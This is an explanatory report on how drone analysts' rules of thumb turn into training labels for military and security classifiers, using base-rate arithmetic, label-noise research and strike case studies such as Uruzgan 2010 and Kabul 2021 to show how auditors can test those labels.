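# How analysts' rules of thumb become training labels in military and security AI

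## Rules of thumb, labels and classifiers

Armed forces, intelligence agencies, police and border services collect more video, phone records and travel data than their staff can look through, and many of them use classifiers for the first pass. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "threat" and "no threat". Most classifiers today learn their sorting rule from examples. Developers give the program thousands of past cases, each with an answer called a label, and it adjusts its internal settings until its own answers match the labels.

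In security work, a training label often records an analyst's opinion. An analyst watching a stranger through a drone's camera cannot ask him what he is doing, so the analyst relies on informal signs such as how he stands, what he carries and which road he takes. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, point out that where fighters wear no uniform, target profiles rest on assumptions about what hostile behaviour looks like, and that peaceful gatherings can be mistaken for enemy activity. A classifier trained on such labels learns the signs the analyst used. It then applies them to new people and outputs the result as a finding, usually with a percentage.

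### From a hole in the ground to a flag

In an invented example, an analyst is watching infrared video from a drone at two in the morning. A man stops beside a road, digs for eleven minutes and walks away. The digging, the hour and the roadside are cues, which are observable details that the analyst treats as signs of something else. The analyst has learned from colleagues an unwritten rule of thumb that people who dig by roads at night are planting bombs. The analyst types "bomb planting" into the clip's record, and that entry is the label. Nobody goes to inspect the hole, so the record does not contain the ground truth, which is what the man was actually doing.

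Two years later a developer gathers several thousand such clips to train a classifier. Software measures properties of each clip, called features: the warm figure's distance from the road, the minutes it stays put, and the time of night. Training looks for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels. Because the analysts applied their rule fairly consistently, the classifier easily learns that same rule. Then a farmer opens an irrigation ditch beside the road at night, when less water evaporates, and the screen shows "bomb planting, 94%". The figure means that clips resembling this one nearly always carried that label, and it is unrelated to whether anyone ever found a bomb.

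The developer wanted to predict bombs but had no record of bombs, so used a record of analysts' opinions instead. A measurable substitute like this is called a proxy. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) give the example of postcodes as a proxy for income. They consider many proxies harmless, but warn about using age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status.

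Engineers use "ground truth" in two senses. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces the phrase to remote sensing in the 1960s, where one definition is information measured directly at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of data collected from afar. In machine learning, it commonly means the labels themselves. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) also draws this contrast. The analyst's entry is an interpretation of data collected from afar, so it is ground truth only in the second sense. A vendor who advertises 97% agreement with "ground truth" may be describing agreement with analysts.

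### How a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

Suppose the labels were accurate and the classifier had learned real signs of bomb planting. Over one season, cameras record 10,000 people who stop beside roads at night, and 10 of them plant a bomb. The base rate, the share of people who have the property sought, is 0.1%. The classifier flags 9 of the 10 bombers. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is 1%.

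One per cent of 9,990 innocent people is about 100, so the unit receives about 109 flags, of which 9 are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here about 8%. The 1% false positive rate is a share of innocent people, not of flagged people, so it doesn't mean that 99% of flags are correct.

The same classifier gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Bombers among 10,000 people | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
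|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 1 | 100 | about 1% |

Developers who test on a collection in which a tenth of the clips show bombs will get the results in the first row, but the unit on the road may get those in the third. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the classifier in the third row classifies 99% of people correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.9%.

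### Scoring a model against its own labels

Developers normally hold back some of their labelled cases and test the finished model on them. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) distinguishes a model's "risk", which is how often it is wrong about the truth, from its "disagreement rate", which is how often it departs from labels that may themselves be faulty. In the roadside example, the same analysts labelled the held-back clips using the same rule, so the test measures the disagreement rate.

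One model can score higher than another against the labels but lower against the truth. Suppose analysts labeled 100 of 1,000 held-back clips "bomb planting", but only 20 of those 100 show bombers. The other 80 show farmers and repair crews, and the analysts missed no bombers. A model that has learned the analysts' rule matches every label and scores 100%. A model that picks out only the 20 clips of real bombers differs from the labels on 80 clips and scores 92%. Measured against the truth, the first model scores 92% and the second scores 100%. A developer who has only the labels will therefore choose the less accurate model.

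A US hospital ran into a version of this problem when its managers, themselves radiologists, assessed five AI tools. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent eleven months in the radiology department during the assessment and describe it in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* Every tool had a high published score against expert labels, but none met the managers' expectations when they tried it out. To find out why, they looked at how experts had made the labels. The labellers for one mammography tool had judged each image without the patient's earlier ones, a shortcut that would count as malpractice in daily work. For the tool that estimates a child's bone age, the field had no outside method of confirming any answer.

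The trials, too, relied largely on expert opinion, because the hospital's own radiologists supplied most of the answers for comparison. A poor result therefore showed that two sets of expert opinion differed, but not which was right. Breast radiologists can later check their judgments against a biopsy or another scan, while the roadside analyst can do so only if someone digs up the hole.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

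Developers sometimes answer criticism of their labels by saying that errors cancel out in a large dataset, which tends to be true only of random errors.

Suppose a tired analyst hits the wrong key on one clip in five, whatever the clip shows. For random flips of this kind Diochnos gives a formula, in which η is the share of labels flipped:

disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η) × risk

With a flip rate η of 20%, a model that is truly wrong 5% of the time disagrees with the labels on 23% of clips, and a model that is truly wrong 20% of the time disagrees on 32%. Both look worse than they are, but the better model still comes out ahead for any flip rate below one half. Random flips mainly increase the amount of data needed. The number of examples that guarantees a good result grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so a flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many examples as with clean labels, and 40% requires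 25 times as many. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports a classifier of handwritten digits that stayed above 90% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one.

Suppose instead that an alert analyst labels every man who digs by a road at night as "bomb planting". For the farmers among them, the error rate is 100%, well above the 50% at which the guarantee stops holding. Training on another million clips labelled by the same rule will only reinforce the error. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that label errors that depend on an example's features were the most challenging for learning.

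The technical names for these errors can mislead because sources define them differently. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses "not at random" for errors that depend on an example's features. Diochnos uses that phrase only for deliberate tampering and classes feature-dependent errors as "at random". An auditor who reads that label errors are "at random" should ask how the term is defined before feeling reassured.

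Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the damage from systematic label errors by planting them in seven public datasets. They switched favourable labels to unfavourable ones for a single group in the training data, then tested the models on data without the planted errors. On a dataset about income, the original model correctly identified high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. Switching the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap to 21 points, as did removing all women from the training data. Switching the labels of all the high-earning women widened it to 55 points.

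The effect was strongest where other features best predicted group membership. On the two datasets where they predicted it least well, the planted errors made no statistically significant difference. In the roadside case, if the wrong labels fall mostly on farmers from one valley and the features include location, the classifier can learn to associate that valley with the wrong label. The experiment needed test data free of the planted errors, which an auditor of a security system rarely has, and the original labels in that data may have contained other errors.

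Having a second analyst label each clip catches only some of these errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the person labelling it, and passing lapses such as fatigue. A second analyst may well expose a lapse or a personal habit. But if the whole unit learned the same rule of thumb, everyone gives the same wrong answer, and their agreement makes the labels look reliable.

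### Where a rule gets in

A rule of thumb can enter the training labels before anyone looks at a clip, through the list of classes and the instructions to labellers. If the only choices are "bomb planting" and "normal activity", an analyst who cannot tell must still pick one. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous" and kept no record of which ones they were. That precaution is sensible for someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, but in a dataset of roadside clips it would label people as planting bombs when the analyst did not know what they were doing. The class list also affects measured accuracy. One classifier of Martian terrain reached 74% accuracy on 14 terrain types, and a retrained version reached 92% after the investigators merged them into five.

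Automatic filters also turn rules of thumb into labels, at a larger scale. A developer can write a labelling function that, for instance, assigns the label "bomb planting" to any figure that stays within ten metres of a road for five minutes after dark. The function can then label a million clips without an analyst seeing any of them.

Other systems start from a seed list, a set of people an agency treats as known members of a group, and search for people who resemble them. If two of six supposed bomb-makers are on the list by mistake, the search also finds people who resemble those two. Another common source of labels is records of past decisions, such as arrests, detentions and strikes. These records show what an officer decided, and they usually cover only people someone chose to stop or target.

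Finally, rules of thumb can enter the labels after the system is running. When an operator clicks "confirm" on the farmer's flag, the system stores the click as a new label, and the next version of the model trains on it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a system that learns from feedback may adopt the preferences of individual users. They also describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output as objective, which makes operators more likely to confirm a flag.

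Blanchard and Bruun sort the sources of bias in military AI under three headings: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. Class lists, filters, seed lists and the choice of past decisions as labels belong to development, where Blanchard and Bruun also place labelling. Operators' approvals belong to use. The beliefs behind the rules mostly predate the software, and the two researchers treat society as the ultimate source of bias. Their example is a dataset that correctly records where forces have targeted terrorist cells. If those forces watched some places far more than others, the accurate record still reproduces that imbalance. The headings can also help an auditor decide where to look, since a contractor may hold the labelling instructions while the unit keeps the log of operators' clicks.

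### Documented, reported, inferred

Few outsiders can follow the whole path from cue to flag, because agencies seldom publish their training data or labelling guides. Claims about these systems therefore fall into three grades. A documented claim rests on a record that others can inspect, such as a manual, a leaked slide, a court filing or the dataset itself. A reported claim rests on what a person, named or anonymous, told a journalist, a researcher or an inquiry. An inferred claim is a conclusion that goes beyond the records and accounts it is drawn from.

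Each step from the rule of thumb to the flag on the farmer gets its own grade. If a training manual listed night digging as a sign of bomb planting, the rule of thumb would be documented. If a former analyst described colleagues labelling clips that way, the labels would be reported. If no outsider had seen the training set, the step from those labels to the flag would be an inference, however plausible, even if the flag itself were documented.

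## Writing down the rule: what drone crews and analysts treat as signs of a threat

To audit a label, someone first has to recover the rule of thumb behind it, and analysts seldom write that rule down. It surfaces in remarks such as "that's what they do" or "nobody drives there at night". Such remarks are hard to prove wrong, because they leave open who "they" are and how often the sign holds. An auditor can rewrite them in a fixed form:

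*In this place and season, people who show cue C are T in a share p of cases.*

The cue C must be something a second viewer could find in the same footage. T must be something a person could check afterwards, such as "was carrying a rifle", which rules out "hostile" and "bad". The share p is the cue's precision when an analyst uses it alone. Precision changes with the base rate, so the claim must name a place and season.

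The richest public collection of such remarks comes from a US airstrike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the official record of what the drone crew said over the radio and among themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union later obtained most of the Army's investigation file, which is more than 2,000 pages long. The military has not released the video, so outsiders cannot compare what the crew believed they saw with the footage.

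### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn a US Special Forces team and Afghan troops landed at the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. They soon intercepted Taliban radio messages calling fighters together. At 4:54 a.m. a gunship crew found vehicles five or six kilometres to the north. The air controller on the ground, who relayed messages between the team's commander and the aircraft, answered that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage".

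Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, treats that reply as the main explanation for what happened over the next four hours. The controller had reached his conclusion before anyone had seen who was in the vehicles, and the remaining work was to find support for it. The only link between the vehicles and the radio messages was that both were in the same area. The Nation (2013) reported that the people on the intercepts spoke Pashto while the passengers spoke Dari.

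The three vehicles held more than 30 civilians. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Geographer Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (1)* (Geographical Imaginations), the first part of an essay based on the Army's file, lists men hoping to find work in Iran, students, shopkeepers and families going to medical appointments.

A Predator drone crew in Nevada took over the watch, while video analysts called screeners followed the same feed from Florida. Almost at once the pilot reported "definite tactical movement". He later told investigators that the people were not moving in the random manner he would expect of "normal civilians". Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* notes that he never said what normal was. At 5:29 the sensor operator, who controlled the camera, noticed a cold spot on the passengers' chests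 in the infrared image. The pilot replied that Afghans had lately been wrapping things in their clothes so that crews could not identify them.

A few minutes later the screeners reported a child beside one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. When the screeners said the child was helping a man load the car, the pilot said this made the child guilty. He also complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report rifles. Over the radio he described the children as "possible children", although the screeners' messages, as a senior sergeant later read them to investigators, did not include the word "possible". Then two figures seemed to scuffle in the back of the pickup, and the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields".

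At 6:17 the passengers got out for the dawn prayer. The crew took the praying as confirmation that they were Taliban. The vehicles soon turned west, away from Khod, and the controller wondered whether they were fleeing or circling round to attack. One screener wrote that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking". According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the drone crew never passed her assessment to the controller.

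At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes the crew had settled on "adolescents", although, as Holder observes, only the description had changed. The controller said that a twelve-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous.

Around eight o'clock, a military lawyer at the operations centre in Kandahar watched the same feed and reached the opposite conclusion. He asked for the distance to Khod, which a colleague measured at 12.8 kilometres. He saw no hostile act or intent, pointed out that rifles are common in Afghanistan, and reasoned that if a child was recognisable in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young. His commander agreed to have helicopters stop and search the vehicles. The commander in Khod did not know about this plan, and at about 8:45 he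 had two other helicopters destroy the convoy.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* reported that the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which indicated women and children. US troops found no weapons. American investigators identified 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" dead and 12 injured, and the Army later made 23 compensation payments for deaths.

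Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the drone crew for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy might not be an attacking force. One of his investigators marked 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed set on confirming a target, and 13 where they altered the screeners' assessments. The crew's commanding officer objected that the grumbling had stayed on the intercom and that the controller had been leaning towards a strike before the drone arrived. The transcript supports his claim about the controller, since the word "bad" came from the ground. His claim about the intercom is weaker, because "possible children" went out over the radio.

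### Six cues as testable claims

The people involved in the Uruzgan strike drew on every kind of cue that an auditor is likely to meet. Rewritten in the fixed form, their rules look like this:

| Cue | How they read it in Uruzgan | Claim to test | Who else shows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture and movement | Men standing apart at a halt are lookouts for fighters | Of groups that post lookouts at night here, a share p are armed units | Travellers who fear the Taliban |
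| Heat signature | A cold spot on the chest is a hidden weapon | Of men with such a spot, a share p have a weapon under their clothes | People in loose, thick clothing |
| Age and sex | Males old enough to fight are fighters | Of males aged 15 to 64 here, a share p are fighters | Nearly all other men |
| Vehicle | People with vehicles are Taliban or have Taliban support | Of people driving in this valley, a share p work with the Taliban | Traders, mechanics, hired drivers |
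| Carried object | A long thin object is a rifle, and a rifle marks an insurgent | Two claims, one for each step | People with tools; armed villagers and off-duty police |
| Pattern of life | Nobody drives down from there at night with lights on unless to reinforce | Of night convoys on this road, a share p are going to a fight | Families on a long journey |

The row on age and sex is the easiest to estimate. The Nation puts the number of Afghan men aged 15 to 64 at about 8.7 million. If the insurgency had 50,000 fighters, all of them in that group, p would be about 0.6% nationwide. It would be higher in the hills around Khod, but nobody in the transcript estimated by how much. McHale found that everyone involved had treated all adult males as legitimate targets. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, then banned the term "military-age male" because it implied that every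 man was a combatant, but The Nation found it in later military documents.

An analyst who treats a carried object as a sign of a threat has to infer first that the object is a weapon and then that the person carrying it is an insurgent, so the rule needs an estimate of how often each inference is right. Suppose that 30% of the long objects seen in infrared are rifles, and that 20% of the men who carry rifles in this district are insurgents. If the two shares are independent, sighting a long object identifies an insurgent about 6% of the time. Both inferences were weak in Uruzgan. The pilot first told investigators of some 200 sightings of long cylindrical objects, then of about 30 weapons, and finally conceded that the screeners had made only one or two definite calls. On the second inference, a Marine colonel told The Nation that southern Helmand alone had 8,000 members of the Afghan forces,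 some of whom carried guns while out of uniform.

The local rule about headlights has a better basis than the others, because it came from Afghan soldiers who said they had seen reinforcements arrive that way before. But they were remembering the convoys that had turned out to be reinforcements. To find p, someone would also have to count the night convoys that passed without incident.

### When a missing weapon counts as a hidden one

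For more than an hour the crew could not confirm any weapons. They explained the lack of rifles by guessing that the men had wrapped them in their clothes, and later that the men had left them in the vehicles. When the controller asked about mortars, the crew said the passengers might be sitting on the tubes.

By elementary probability, seeing a weapon and not seeing one cannot both be signs of guilt. Suppose a camera would reveal a weapon in 60 of 100 insurgent groups and 20 of 100 civilian groups, and a crew initially considers the two kinds equally likely. If the crew sees a weapon, the probability that the group is insurgent rises from 50% to 75%, because 60 of the 80 groups with visible weapons are insurgent. If the crew sees none, the probability falls to 33%, because 40 of the 120 groups without visible weapons are insurgent.

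If the pilot was right about concealment, and a camera would reveal weapons in only 10 of every 100 insurgent groups, a group without visible weapons would have a 53% probability of being insurgent, barely above the starting point. A group with a visible rifle would have only a 33% probability, because most of those carrying rifles openly would be civilians. A crew that believes in concealment should therefore treat a visible rifle as a sign that a group is less likely to be insurgent, but the Uruzgan crew counted the rifles they thought they saw as further proof that the group was insurgent.

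An auditor can look for this pattern by asking what observation would have counted as innocent. McHale's team put a similar question to the air controller, who answered that the convoy could have "travelled north". It had driven west, away from the controller's team, but that had not been enough to make it seem innocent. A dataset's labelling guide should specify what counts as innocent, with examples of clips that an analyst would mark as harmless.

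The pilot told investigators that assuming a flanking attack was "the most conservative call", because it kept the soldiers on the ground safe. He was judging which mistake would be worse, not how likely an attack was, and a commander may be entitled to make that judgement. It causes trouble in a training label, because the classifier cannot distinguish "possible flanking, assume the worst" from "flanking".

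### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Eleven years later a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul's airport, and intelligence reports warned that the next attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Three days after the bombing, a US drone crew followed a white Corolla through the city for about eight hours. In the morning the car stopped near a building that analysts associated with Islamic State. The driver collected a bag and visited an office, and in the afternoon he and other men loaded the car with containers, which the analysts took for explosives. Shortly before five o'clock the crew fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of a house.

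The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American food charity. The bag held a laptop, and the containers held water for his family. The missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first cited a large second explosion as proof that the car had carried a bomb, but a gas tank was the more likely cause. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not admit that the strike had killed civilians until 17 September, after reporters from The New York Times had visited the site and reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage.

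That November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force Inspector General, attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (reading new observations as support for what one already believes) and poor communication. He found no violation of law. He disclosed that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he considered the child easy to miss. He recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

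The New York Times later sued for Central Command's own investigation and published its contents in January 2023. They show how the bias affected analysts' interpretation of particular cues. Analysts judged the package to be explosives partly because the men handled it carefully, and they took the car's winding route as an attempt to avoid cameras. But people also handle laptops carefully, and a driver who picks up colleagues and runs errands will take a winding route.

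The car itself told the analysts very little. Imagine a city with 100,000 cars, of which 30,000 are white Corollas and one contains a bomb. If a completely reliable source reports that the bomb is in a white Corolla, the chance that any given white Corolla is the right one rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 30,000. If the source had named a model of which the city has 20, the chance would be 1 in 20. The general rule is that a cue multiplies the odds of a threat by the ratio

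share of threats that show the cue ÷ share of non-threats that show the cue

For the white Corolla, that ratio is 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3, and more confidence in the source cannot raise it. An auditor who finds "vehicle matches description" in a label's justification should ask how many vehicles in the area match it.

The longer analysts watch an innocent person, the more likely they are to see something that looks suspicious. Suppose an ordinary driver has a 10% chance of doing something that looks suspicious from above in any half hour. Over eight hours, or sixteen half hours, the chance of at least one such moment is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, if the half hours are independent. Long surveillance helps only if analysts also record the hours in which the person did nothing unusual and count them in his favour. They also cannot multiply the ratios for the stops, the bag and the containers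 as if these were separate clues, since one ordinary day at work would explain all three.

### Signature strikes and the counting of the dead

In Uruzgan and Kabul the crews believed they were responding to an imminent attack. A signature strike, by contrast, targets people whose names are unknown because of how they behave. The CIA used such strikes in Pakistan from 2008, and both the agency and the military later used them in Yemen. Becker and Shane reported in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (The New York Times, 2012) that some State Department officials found the criteria too lax. The officials joked that when the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks, it thought it had found a training camp. They also noted that men loading fertiliser into a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers.

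In *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013) collected 14 signatures from press reports and court documents. He considered some of them, such as handling explosives, legally sufficient to make a person a target, and others insufficient, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity. Handling explosives is an act that someone could later verify, whereas the military-age signature repeats the row on age and sex in the table above. The government has never published its own list, so this report treats the signatures as reported, not confirmed.

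Pattern-of-life surveillance can miss people who never come outdoors. In January 2015, the US struck an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan–Pakistani border after officials had watched it for hundreds of hours and judged that no civilians were present. The missiles killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom their captors had kept out of sight.

The way officials counted the dead made errors like these hard to see. Becker and Shane reported that the administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Holder quotes an intelligence community source who similarly told The Intercept that such men were recorded as enemies killed in action. Under that rule, a strike that kills only men is nearly always recorded as a success. A classifier trained with these records as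 labels would learn the counting rule along with the cues. The international force in Afghanistan told The Nation that it had never targeted and killed a military-age male who later turned out not to be an insurgent, but a force using such a counting rule could make that claim regardless of whom it had killed.

Captures offer a rough check on suspicion, since prisoners can be questioned. According to The Nation, the journalist Gareth Porter found in official data that within days US forces released more than 80% of the supposed Taliban they seized in special operations raids, and eventually about 90%. This suggests that suspicion may have predicted Taliban membership poorly in the cases someone checked. But release does not prove innocence, and raiders choose their targets differently from drone crews.

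### What the civilian casualty files add

For *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and compared many of them with what she found at the sites. The military had mistaken ordinary motorcyclists riding "in formation" for the signature of a coming attack. Analysts had mistaken rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters. In Ramadi in 2015, a crew watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position, and the military's later review concluded that the object was a child.

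The Pentagon's assessments attributed only 4% of the casualty cases to misidentification. At the sites that The New York Times visited, misidentification played a major part in 17% of the strikes and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The two percentages cover different sets of strikes, so the gap between them is not an error rate. More important for an auditor, Khan found that the military's reviewers seldom visited a site or interviewed a survivor, and mostly went back to the video that had misled the crew. A reviewer who uses the same rule as the crew will usually agree with them, as would a second analyst from the same unit.

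### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

Since September 2025 the US military has attacked boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, counted more than 60 attacks and over 200 deaths by June 2026. The campaign is continuing, and Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported another attack on 30 November.

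When announcing strikes, Southern Command has typically cited intelligence that the boat was on a known trafficking route, but has not released that intelligence. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing in October 2025 that Pentagon officials did not think they needed to identify the people on board. The public therefore knows only the broad cues: the route, the type of boat, and some asserted link to a trafficking group.

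The first boat, attacked on 2 September 2025, is the best described. The 40-foot speedboat, with four 200-horsepower engines, left the Venezuelan coast at night with 11 people on board. Government officials told Turse that it turned back after those aboard noticed a US aircraft, and that the military attacked it anyway. It carried an unusual number of people. Almost all the later strikes killed between one and four, and a government source remarked that putting 11 people on a drug run would be a high risk for a cartel. According to Turse, a senior officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff said in a classified congressional briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking.

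Something close to p has been measured for boats, though not for convoys. The Coast Guard has long stopped and searched suspect vessels, and Senator Rand Paul, citing its statistics, said in October 2025 that about a quarter of them turn out to carry no drugs. If the military selects boats by similar cues, perhaps one in four of its targets would carry none either. Its intelligence may be better or worse than the Coast Guard's, and the strikes can't show which, because a missile usually destroys the cargo along with the crew. Even finding drugs would not establish who the passengers were, since a boat can carry both cocaine and trafficked people.

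No public evidence shows that anyone has trained a model on footage from the Uruzgan strike, the Kabul strike, the signature strikes or the boat strikes. The link between these cues and a classifier is still an inference, but it is reasonable to investigate because the Pentagon's Project Maven has trained image-recognition software on drone video.

### When an expert's eye can be trusted

Experienced analysts often object that such cases leave out the many times their instincts were right, and psychological research partly supports them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to reconcile their different views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse and nurses who spotted infections in premature babies before the tests did. Kahneman had studied confident experts, such as stock pickers, who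 did little better than chance. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

| Cue | Is the link regular? | Does the analyst learn the answer soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Posture and movement | Weakly; fear makes civilians and fighters act alike | Rarely, unless troops stop the people |
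| Heat signature | Partly; gunfire shows reliably, but cloth and weather vary | Only if someone searches the person |
| Age and sex | Yes for telling a child from an adult in a good image; no for who is a fighter | Possible for age in training; rare for fighters |
| Vehicle | Yes for recognising a model; no for intent, since attackers can change cars | For the model, yes; for intent, seldom |
| Carried object | Partly for shape; for hostility it depends on local custom | For shape, in exercises with known objects |
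| Pattern of life | Weakly; routines differ by place, and opponents adapt | Slowly or never |

The answers split because most cues combine a perceptual judgement with a judgement about status or intent. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of the tasks in their job and unskilled at others, without noticing where the boundary lies. The Uruzgan screeners recognised children in a grainy infrared image, and one of them judged correctly from a map that the convoy was leaving. The drone crew argued for hours about whether one vehicle was a Jeep, a Suzuki or a Ford. Somebody could have identified the vehicle from a photograph taken on the ground, but no photograph would have shown what the passengers intended.

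Analysts do receive some feedback on status, but it can mislead. While the Uruzgan crew were looking for weapons, the sensor operator recalled a strike a few weeks earlier. A crew had watched a group for hours without seeing a rifle, and pictures of the bodies then showed plenty of weapons. He learned from this real outcome that men who look unarmed are armed. But such pictures exist only for groups that someone attacked, not for those that crews watched and left alone, so he could not know how often the lesson was false.

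Kahneman and Klein give an older example of feedback that confirms a bad rule. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true. A force that counts every dead man as an enemy gives its analysts similar feedback, because its records will show that they identified an enemy whether or not they did.

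Crews tend to get clear feedback on a mistaken strike when the military has to account for the victims. In April 2011 a Predator pilot saw three blurred shapes in an Afghan poppy field and thought at first that they might be animals. Then he saw muzzle flashes and decided they were Taliban firing on a Marine patrol. An analyst in Indiana noticed that they were shooting away from the Marines, but his doubts never reached the pilot. The missile killed two Americans, Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and the Navy medic Benjamin Rast. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes the 381-page investigation that followed. When the pilot replayed the video, he was "completely confused" at having seen the exact opposite of what it showed. If the three had been Afghan villagers with rifles, the clip might well have stayed labeled as Taliban fighters.

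## Checking labels drawn on drone and thermal images

A clip like the one from the poppy field becomes training data when an annotator draws a box around each figure and labels it with a word from a list. The annotator may be an intelligence analyst, a contractor or a gig worker paid per image. To judge how reliable a label is, an auditor has to reconstruct how the annotator chose it.

### From footage to boxes

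The developer first decides which classes of object to label, then writes instructions for labeling them. The instructions cover whether to draw a box around a man half hidden by a wall, whether a pickup with a mounted gun is a "truck" or a "weapon", and what to do with a shape nobody can identify. Developers revise them as odd cases turn up, so boxes drawn in the first month may follow different rules from boxes drawn in the third. An auditor should ask for every version of the instructions, with dates, and find out whether anyone redrew the older boxes.

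In video, one judgement can produce many labels. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, and annotators often draw the box on a few of them and let software fill in the positions between. If an analyst decides in the first second that a man is a "fighter", that decision adds 1,800 images labelled "fighter" to the dataset. The number of boxes is therefore a poor measure of the amount of evidence, and an auditor should ask how many separate people and scenes the annotators judged.

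A second reader may then mark the same frames. To compare two boxes, developers usually calculate their "intersection over union":

area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

To check whether two readers drew the same box, auditors commonly divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and count a score above 0.5 as a match. Suppose a person seen from high up fills a box of 10 by 20 pixels, and the second reader places the same box three pixels further right and three lower. The boxes share 119 pixels and together cover 281, so they score 0.42, which is not a match. The same shift on a truck of 40 by 80 pixels scores 0.80. Poor agreement about people in drone footage may therefore come from the small size of the boxes. Agreement on a box's position also doesn't show that "fighter" is the right label for the person inside it, so auditors need agreement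 on position and agreement on labels reported separately.

When readers disagree about a label, some projects take a vote and others let a senior analyst decide. If two of three readers choose "rifle" and the third chooses "shovel", many datasets keep only "rifle", and training then gives that box the same weight as a unanimous one. A senior analyst who settles every dispute alone applies a personal rule of thumb to the hardest cases. Projects can store the individual votes with almost no extra effort, and an auditor should check the clips with split votes first.

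### Objects, activities and status

Labels differ in how much the annotator has to add to the picture:

| Kind of label | Example | What the annotator adds | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Truck | Knowledge of how trucks look from above | A sharper image, another sensor or a visit |
| Activity, as movement | Digging | A judgement about where the movement starts and ends | Usually the rest of the clip |
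| Activity, with a purpose | Loitering, bomb planting | A reason for the movement | An inspection of the place, or the person's own account |
| Status | Combatant | Membership, role or intent | Records, questioning or captured documents; occasionally a visible uniform |

An auditor can place a label in the table by asking whether it would have to change if they learned something that no camera could have recorded. Suppose the man digging beside the road turns out to be the farmer opening his ditch. "Person" and "digging" are still correct, but "loitering" is wrong because it implies that he has no good reason to be there. "Bomb planting" and "combatant" are also wrong.

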